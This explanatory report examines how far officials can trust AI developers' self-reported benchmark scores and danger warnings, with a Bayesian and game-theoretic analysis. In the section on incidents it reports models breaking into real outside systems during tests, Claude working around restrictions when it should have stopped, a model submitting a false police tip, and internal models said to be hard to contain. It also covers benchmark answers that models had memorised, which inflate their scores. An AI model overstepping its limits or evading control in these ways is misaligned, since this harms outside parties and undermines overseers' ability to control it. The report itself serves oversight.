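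The testing company Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on its own knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model. Tests as different as these can give very different rates for the same model, but OpenAI and Artificial Analysis agree that Astra hallucinates much less than its predecessor. An official can rely on that finding more than on either company's percentage. On Artificial Analysis's broader intelligence index, however, Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced.

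### A developer rejects a benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create in 2024, and asked other developers to stop too. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model passes if its solution satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained that many of those tests were faulty and that models had already seen some of the answers.

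OpenAI's staff chose 138 of the 500 problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the sample. For example, some tests required a function to have a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample included only problems that o3 had not solved reliably. But the flawed problems, about 82 in all, mean that at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

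If no model could solve those 82 problems without having seen the answers, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure progress. A model that scored well above 84% might look better at programming even if it had only seen more of the answers.

To check for that, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized details of each problem, in up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI also reported evidence against itself, including that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 nearly impossible tasks.

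OpenAI had some self-interest in abandoning the benchmark, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record on it. But OpenAI published its method and examples, admitted that its own model was affected, and reached a conclusion that an independent institute shares. The episode also shows a weakness in outside checks. If a model has memorised the answers, an independent tester who runs the same benchmark will get the same inflated score as the developer.

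### A systematic comparison

Epoch AI has made the most systematic comparison so far of developers' scores with independent ones. It used GPQA, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. For each developer it tracks, it took the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself, and compared the score in the developer's paper or announcement with the result of its own standardised runs. Most reported scores were close to Epoch AI's, which suggested that "systematic over-estimation is rare".

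This is better evidence about developers' general honesty than any collection of famous cases, because Epoch AI did not choose the models for being controversial. However, it covers only one benchmark, on which agreement should be relatively easy. A model answers multiple-choice questions without using tools or keeping track of a long task, so fewer settings can differ than in a test of AI agents. The questions are also public, so models may have trained on them, which could inflate both the developer's score and Epoch AI's.

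The comparison cannot detect selective reporting either. A developer might report its GPQA score accurately and leave out the benchmarks on which its model does badly. CAISI found this pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An official can reasonably assume that a published score is close to what an outsider would measure under the same conditions, but the score may still not give a fair picture of the model.

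### What made some claims more reliable

The claims that held up best left the developer little control over the evidence, or made that control irrelevant.

| Claim | Who chose the tasks | Could the developer choose its best result? | What an outsider needs for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold at CASP | The contest's organisers | No, it answered before seeing the solutions | The measured protein shapes |
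| A machine-checked proof | Often the developer | Yes, but this cannot make it wrong | The proof file and a computer |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | Partly, through the adapted setup | Hidden games and access to the model |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with OpenAI's money | Yes | Private problems and the same version of the model |
| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | The site's visitors | Yes, from many versions | Records of the private tests |
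| The Gemini video | Google | Yes | The prompts and unedited footage |

Developers cannot train on hidden tasks, so ARC Prize reports top scores only on task sets it has not published, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Testing every model with the same setup makes scores comparable, though it can understate what a model does in ordinary use. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that outside auditors test models with both the company's setup and a standard one and report both scores, which ARC Prize now does for ARC-AGI-3.

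The Erdős claim was also very easy to check, and it was wrong. Easy checking does not make people more careful, but it lets others catch their errors quickly. Bloom needed only his knowledge of the subject to refute Weil's post, whereas an independent figure for o3 took about four months to appear.

Some checks are also too expensive for all but a few critics. A critic can check a formal proof on a laptop for almost nothing. But ARC Prize ran the first GPT-6 Astra twelve times, at six levels of reasoning in each of two setups, and its published costs for those runs total about $359,000.

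## Do developers overstate danger or understate it?

Developers have done both. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model for fear of misuse, and nine months later it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but conceded in a private version of the same report that it might be. Outsiders find claims about danger harder to check than scores or proofs, because a warning usually concerns harm that has not happened. If the harm never comes, the warning may have been wrong or the precautions may have worked.

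### Warnings as advertising

A developer that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in the essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for criticism that accepts the hype about a technology and attacks the technology on that basis. For example, a critic who warns that social media companies can control people's minds is repeating what those companies tell advertisers.

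Vinsel was writing about academics, journalists and film-makers. People who apply the word to developers make a stronger charge, that companies create the alarm themselves because investors and customers will take "too dangerous to release" to mean "better than anything on sale".

Some critics also accuse developers of frightening officials into writing rules that suit the companies. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X in October 2025 that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks was replying to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark had called today's AI "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

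One test of this is California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a month earlier. The law makes developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but its main duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei pointed out this threshold in his reply to Sacks. It is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups but a weaker one to the charge of capture, because Anthropic already published such a framework and so had less to change than a large competitor without one.

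Sacks, a technology investor, had interests of his own. In April 2026 he treated the warning about Claude Mythos Preview as mostly genuine, so even he did not think Anthropic's motives were enough to discredit every warning it gave.

### GPT-2

People who accuse developers of overstating danger usually cite GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user gives it. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the largest on 5 November.

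In its November announcement, *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*, OpenAI wrote, "We've seen no strong evidence of misuse so far." The staged release cannot fully explain the lack of evidence, because two researchers at Brown University had published their own copy of the largest model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The largest version was also only slightly more convincing than the previous one, which was half its size. Readers in a Cornell study that OpenAI cited gave their output credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10, respectively.

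OpenAI added that it could not know about every threat and that misuse would become more likely as such models improved. That forecast was right. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its much better later models. It also said that the operations did not seem to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. OpenAI had therefore overstated the danger of GPT-2 itself but had correctly identified how people would try to misuse later models.

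The advertising charge is harder to apply to GPT-2, because OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell when it gave the warning. But it needed money for computing power. It set up a profit-making company the following month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Nobody has shown that the warning helped attract the investment. Amodei and Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, so people who suspected a publicity stunt in April 2026 could point out that some of the same people had withheld a model before.

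### Does caution cost a developer money?

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, although it withheld its strongest model from the public for most of that quarter. Its accounts therefore do not show the loss of sales that is often cited, in reply to the charge, as a reason no company would hold back its best product for publicity. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's filing for a public share sale, puts second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion, up 1,368% on a year earlier. Subtracting that from Huxiu's half-year total gives $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the first week of the second quarter and did not offer the public a model of the same class until 9 June.

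Anthropic's revenue then rose by about 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Customers could buy access to Fable 5 throughout that quarter. These figures cannot show that withholding Mythos Preview helped sales, because customers were also buying Anthropic's other models, and revenue might have grown even faster with a full release. But they do not support the idea that withholding the model was expensive.

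Two other considerations make the sacrifice look smaller. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter, which suggests it was short of capacity and could use the chips it saved by withholding one model to serve customers of another. The restricted launch also brought prestige. Some of the world's largest companies became partners, the Treasury wanted access, and European officials negotiated for months to get it.

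The warning did harm Anthropic in June, when the government's restrictions led it to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. But Anthropic had not chosen that harm, so it is weak evidence of how sincere the company had been in April. A sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity if the company could foresee it and an insincere company would have refused to make it.

### Outsiders who share the concern

People with no AI model to sell, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have given similar warnings. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, became more worried in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI was speeding up AI research far more than they had expected. They all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as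 roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

People outside the AI companies are alarmed too, but their evidence is not always independent. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because of an estimate by METR, the non-profit evaluator, which had based it on Anthropic's internal data. If those data were misleading, Anthropic, METR and the forecasters would all be wrong together. Kokotajlo also used to work at OpenAI, and forecasters who have publicly predicted rapid progress have reputations at stake. Outside agreement is most useful when the outsider has a different kind of evidence, as AISI had when it ran Mythos Preview on its own test networks.

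Outsiders can also be too calm. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic and OpenAI staff had been saying openly that their inside information was alarming, and that people should have believed them.

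Finally, a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and AISI's results on Mythos Preview are a good example. But when a developer offers only its word, its motive is one of the few things an official can use to judge the claim.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does not fit the charge that developers' warnings are only advertising. If they were, developers would announce impressive dangers, such as superhuman hacking, and keep quiet about embarrassing ones, such as a safeguard that did not work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that some of the new information was alarming and that Anthropic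 "did not have to disclose" it, but he added the condition that the company was not silently omitting the worst.

### What the August report left out

Anthropic did omit something on one important subject, the danger that AI will automate AI research, which could make models improve faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses this danger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised the public version on 14 August, the day it appeared. According to that summary, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. This made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe it was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

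METR also read a private version of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

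The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as they did in their fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than something else such as more computing power. Anthropic wrote this rule, revised it after its previous risk report, and judged whether it had been met.

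On 5 November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but concluded that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration. It found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

METR (2026) had found a related fault in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought the answers were little evidence about the overall risk. A company can reach a reassuring conclusion through weak analysis as well as concealment, and an official who reads only the conclusion cannot tell which happened.

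### How fast was Anthropic going?

METR published a separate study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

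Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
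| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Officials should remember the range as well as the headline figure, because a figure of 1.1 times would mean almost nothing had changed.

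METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October. If the causes of a doubling multiply together, AI alone produced a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, which is also the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Anthropic's public statement in August about the speed-up due to AI may therefore still have been literally true in October. Anthropic's fault was that it shared its doubts about a figure so close to the threshold with METR but told the public only the reassuring part.

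"Twice as fast" may also sound milder than it is. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates that doubling the pace of progress requires a speed-up of perhaps ten times in researchers' own work. She reasons that models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress, so they must arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery without more computing power takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine. Cotra reaches her estimate of ten by also allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

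In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put that speed-up at about twelve times, surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra stresses that her figure could be much too high or much too low. But her calculation shows how an accurate number for the company's overall progress can lead readers to underestimate what is happening inside it.

### The missing evidence

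Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's study, and METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

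Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is credible, since a description of how it speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. Publishing that description might also make the danger worse, if the danger comes from developers racing each other. But Anthropic could give the same explanation if it were hiding something awkward, and readers could not tell the difference. METR noted that the redactions left people relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

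METR was able to publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. That counts against the idea that Anthropic was suppressing bad news. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had redacted nothing from a lighter review of another part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it could have vetoed the whole review. That review relied only on the internal risk report, so it contained less that a competitor could use.

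The redactions could mislead readers about the strength of the case. Someone who sees only the benchmark index, with its range from 1.1 to 2.9, might reasonably think the evidence is weak, but METR based its judgement on more than the index. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger, and he wants Congress to obtain the unredacted report.

### What Anthropic told investors

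Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the same weeks, so it also had to describe the threshold to investors. American law makes a company liable for misleading statements or omissions in the filing for such a sale, which gives it a reason for caution that it does not have when writing a blog post.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | AI is not yet doubling the speed of research |
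| 2 November | First amendment to the share filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is "uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the share filing | Anthropic has met it |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the last two documents and points out that both can be true. The system card is about a single model. In the filing, Anthropic says it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. But an official who read only the system card on 9 November would have believed almost the opposite of what investors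 learned the next day.

Anthropic went from "not yet" to "met" in less than three months, but the order of events does not show that METR forced the change. Anthropic filed its first amendment, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), three days before METR published. But METR had been working inside the company since August, and Anthropic's staff may have known what it was finding. The company's lawyers may also have pressed for a plainer statement.

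In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's original filing for investors, dated 26 October, played down the danger "quite a lot". The filing mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly and treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's business plan depended on AI improving AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei had warned about the same process in September, when he called on developers to slow down.

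Mowshowitz worries a great deal about extinction, and a reader with other concerns might find the filing frank. Huxiu counted nine safety risk factors in it, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. But the comparison with the September essay is fair, because the essay gave self-improving AI as a reason to slow the whole industry down, while the filing also described it as the way to stay ahead.

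### How late the news can be

Anthropic's estimate of its research speed was a judgement. In other cases in 2026, developers' models acted on real computer systems in ways the companies had not intended, and the question was how soon anyone found out.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and METR has since investigated the incident. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, the company explained that a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet, but it also judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting signs that the systems were real. UK government testers reported a separate case.

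Meta and Google confirmed to reporters that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September. An official looking for such cases in June would have found little in the public record.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

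The clearest delay among these cases involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, which in July submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did no harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. The public learned of it ten to fourteen weeks after it happened.

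A developer that has not noticed an incident will understate the danger even if it is honest. Better incentives or a legal deadline would not have helped Anthropic notice the false tip in July. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the period starts when they discover it. When a developer says it knows of no loss of control, officials should ask how it would detect one and how long it took to find the last one.

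These disclosures also count against the view that developers publicise only dangers that make their models look impressive. A model that breaks into another company may impress some customers, but Anthropic also published a case in which a model sent a false murder tip to the police, which gives customers no reason to buy it. The later disclosures are weaker evidence of candour than the first, because silence became riskier for all developers once several had admitted to break-ins.

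### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

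OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This last point is important because a model can do damage from inside the company that built it, as the break-ins during testing showed.

If the report is right, both companies' public accounts were calmer than the views of many of their employees. Employees with shares in a developer stand to lose money if it stops releasing models, so such doubts go against their interest. But the sources are anonymous, "many" could mean a few dozen people or a majority, and people who worry about AI risk may be more likely to talk to a reporter. A believer in criti-hype would also expect a company about to sell shares to leak claims that its models are too powerful to release.

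Some of these doubts were public. Amodei had asked in September for the whole industry to slow down, and McCandlish agreed in public with much of METR's assessment. The Axios report mainly added that ordinary staff doubted whether specific, unreleased models could be controlled. Outsiders could check that only if the companies let them test those models. METR had not tested Anthropic's unreleased models or asked to, and worked instead from records and interviews.

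### Judging each claim separately

Officials in 2026 would have been wrong to assume that Anthropic always overstated danger. Mythos Preview had overrated the severity of many of the software flaws it found, but Anthropic's August figure for research speed was too low.

Both errors fit Anthropic's interests. Higher severity ratings made Project Glasswing look more necessary without committing Anthropic to anything, while a higher estimate of research speed would have crossed a threshold in the company's own safety policy. This does not prove that Anthropic skewed either number on purpose. An AI model made the original severity ratings, and the private estimate of research speed really was just below two.

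The direction can also change within a single document. In its filing, Anthropic told investors that its research was accelerating, which they might welcome, but according to Mowshowitz it played down what the acceleration could lead to. Officials who read such a document should ask whether the developer would have gained or lost by making each claim about danger stronger.

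## How much should a self-reported result change one's mind?

A self-reported result is good evidence only if the developer would have been much less likely to publish it if it were false. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, because it was equally likely either way. A ratio of 10 is strong support, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

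Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, converts the ratio into a new belief. It uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a certain ability. The developer would announce the ability with probability 0.95 if the model had it, and with probability 0.40 if it didn't, because of a faulty test, a lucky run or wishful thinking. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. An announcement should therefore raise the official's odds from 0.25 to 0.59, which is a probability of about 37%.

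Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 200 have the ability, and developers announce it for 190 of them. The other 800 lack it, but developers announce it for 320 of them. That makes 510 announcements, of which 190, or 37%, are true.

An independent tester then examines the 510 announced models. In this test, 90% of the models that have the ability pass, as do 10% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 9. Since 171 capable models and 32 others pass, the official's belief that a model has the ability rises to about 84% if it passes and drops to about 6% if it fails.

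The official has the least evidence about the 0.40, the chance of announcing something false. The result depends heavily on it.

| Chance that the developer announces a false claim | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.40 | 2.4 | 37% |
| 0.10 | 9.5 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 95 | 96% |

A machine-checked proof belongs near the bottom of this table, whoever publishes it. For other results, the right row depends on the claim as well as the company. Epoch AI found that most of the scores developers reported on the science benchmark GPQA were close to those it measured itself, so a claim like "our model scored 90% on GPQA" belongs fairly low in the table. "Our model reasons like a scientist" belongs much higher up, because a developer with a good GPQA score could easily say it even if it were false. An official who considers only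 how far to trust the company will wrongly discount both claims equally.

### Two tests with the same flaw

The official could multiply the two ratios only because the tester's errors had nothing to do with the developer's. Strictly, the ratio for the second test should compare how often models pass among those that developers have already announced:

P(pass | ability real, announced) ÷ P(pass | ability not real, announced)

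Suppose the tester borrows the developer's test setup, and half of the 320 false announcements came from a fault in that setup, such as leaked answers. The tester reproduces the fault, so those 160 models all pass, along with 16 (10%) of the other 160. In total, 176 models without the ability and 171 with it now pass, so the official's belief should be 49%, not 84%. If the tester merely reran the developer's files and got the same output every time, all 510 models would pass and the belief should stay at 37%.

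*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that developers' internal evaluations tend to be insufficient because developers have the wrong incentives and cannot fully anticipate the risks of what they build. An outside tester who uses the developer's setup corrects for the incentives but may miss the same risks. Testing with a second setup as well, as ARC Prize does, helps to reveal them.

### One record out of twenty

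A developer can also mislead by running many tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose a new model is no better than the last one, but has a 5% chance of setting a record by luck on each benchmark. In 20 independent tests, the chance that it sets no record is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false record is about 64%.

Now suppose a better model sets a record on any given benchmark 80% of the time. If the developer named the benchmark in advance, a record has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16, and raises a 20% belief to 80%. If the developer chose the best of 20 results, a better model was almost certain to set at least one record, and an ordinary one had a 64% chance. The ratio is then only about 1.6, and the belief rises to 28%, even though the announcement could be worded identically in both cases.

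If staff simply publish their most exciting result, the published record will be skewed even if nobody lies. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), though very critical of developers, concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard to prove. *GardenBench* (2026), citing earlier research, reports that companies often publish their own evaluations selectively.

Real benchmarks overlap, so 64% is probably too high. If all 20 measured the same thing, the chance of a false record would be only 5%, but a false record on one would mean a false record on all of them. Several records on similar benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence than the same number on unrelated benchmarks.

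A statistician who knew there had been 20 tests could correct for them by requiring a result that luck would produce only 0.25% of the time on any one test, which keeps the overall chance of a false record just below 5%. An official can make this correction only if the developer discloses how many tests it ran.

### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the main theory. Its simplest lesson is that people learn nothing from cheap talk by someone who always wants them to think as highly of a product as possible. If the phrase "our most capable model yet" impressed readers more than other phrases, every developer would use it, however good or bad its model was.

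Let t be the model's true ability and a(m) the reader's estimate of it after message m. A developer that wants a(m) to be as high as possible, whatever t is, will always choose the message with the highest a(m). That message is then equally likely for every value of t, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Cheap talk can be informative if the two sides' interests partly agree. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be somewhat higher than the truth, but not as high as possible. The speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies. For example, suppose an AI model's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its developer wants an estimate 0.1 above the truth. The developer can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the listener responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A developer whose AI model is exactly at 0.3 wants an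 estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages. If the gap between the desired estimate and the truth shrinks to 0.02, the developer can credibly distinguish five ranges. If the gap is 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing.

A developer that warns officials about danger may want them to take its warnings seriously, but not so seriously that they restrict its models, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. Officials can learn something from such warnings, but they should not read much into small differences in wording.

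A false statement can damage a developer's reputation or, in a share filing, make it legally liable, so many of a developer's statements are not pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Benchmark scores are closer to verifiable disclosure, because outsiders can often repeat the test once the model is public.

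### What silence means

If a seller can prove how good a product is but doesn't, buyers should assume the worst. Milgrom proved this in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them, and noted that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

In a hypothetical case, five developers' models scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, where higher is better. Officials know that each developer has a score. If all five keep quiet, officials assume each model scored the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 publish. The other three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes as well. Officials can now infer that the silent developer's model scored 10.

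A developer keeps quiet about its score only if that score is no higher than the average among developers who keep quiet. If the quiet developers' scores differ, at least one is above that average, and that developer will report its score. This repeats until only developers with the lowest score keep quiet.

An official can even learn more from a developer's silence than from an announcement. In the worked example, developers say nothing about 10 of the 200 models that have the ability and 480 of the 800 that lack it. When a developer says nothing about a model, the official should therefore put the chance that it has the ability at 10 out of 490, or about 2%.

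Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only some of the facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one presented. Similarly, an official who sees six comparable scores and knows that the developer ran 20 tests should assume that the other 14 scores are no better than the lowest of the six.

This reasoning fails when readers cannot tell what the developer measured. Milgrom assumed that buyers could detect whether a seller was withholding something, and left open the case where buyers do not know how many results exist. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) later studied managers who might or might not have information to reveal. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a test that is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result keeps quiet, and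 buyers cannot tell that seller from one with no result.

Let p be the chance that the model is good and r the chance that the developer has a conclusive result. If developers publish good results and hide bad ones, then:

P(good | silence) = p(1 − r) ÷ (1 − pr)

With p at 50%, silence lowers the belief to zero if the developer certainly has a result, to 33% if there is a 50% chance it has one, and to 47% if there is a 10% chance. Officials should therefore be suspicious when a developer leaves out a benchmark that all its competitors report, but can infer little from silence about an obscure test. This also gives developers a reason not to reveal which tests they have run.

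People often give silence too little weight, even when it should count heavily. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which senders could reveal or withhold a fact. Senders revealed favourable facts and hid unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders withheld a fact, unless they received repeated feedback. Officials seldom get such feedback, because they may never learn what a developer left out.

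### Signals that cost something

An act that requires effort or money can be convincing if it would have required more of a liar. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of this theory, uses Michael Spence's model of education as its main example. In the model, able workers get a degree because it is easier for them, while less able workers decide it is not worth the effort. Employers can then infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

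Let B be what a developer gains if people believe its claim. Let c(true) be the cost of the signal if the claim is true and c(false) the cost if it is false. The signal separates honest developers from dishonest ones if:

c(true) < B < c(false)

A lavish launch event is not evidence that a model works, because the developer would spend the same on it either way. Inviting outside testers to examine the model and publish whatever they find may be evidence for the developer's claim even before the testers report, because the developer would lose some staff time if the claim were true but would be publicly embarrassed if it were false. The invitation is not evidence if the developer can veto what the testers publish.

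### Statements against the speaker's interest

A statement deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interest, and the likelihood ratio explains why. Let G be what the developer gains from being believed, which is negative if the statement hurts it. Let v be the extra cost of saying something false, such as the risk of exposure. Let F(x) be the chance that a developer speaks when its net gain from doing so is x. Then:

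likelihood ratio = F(G) ÷ F(G − v)

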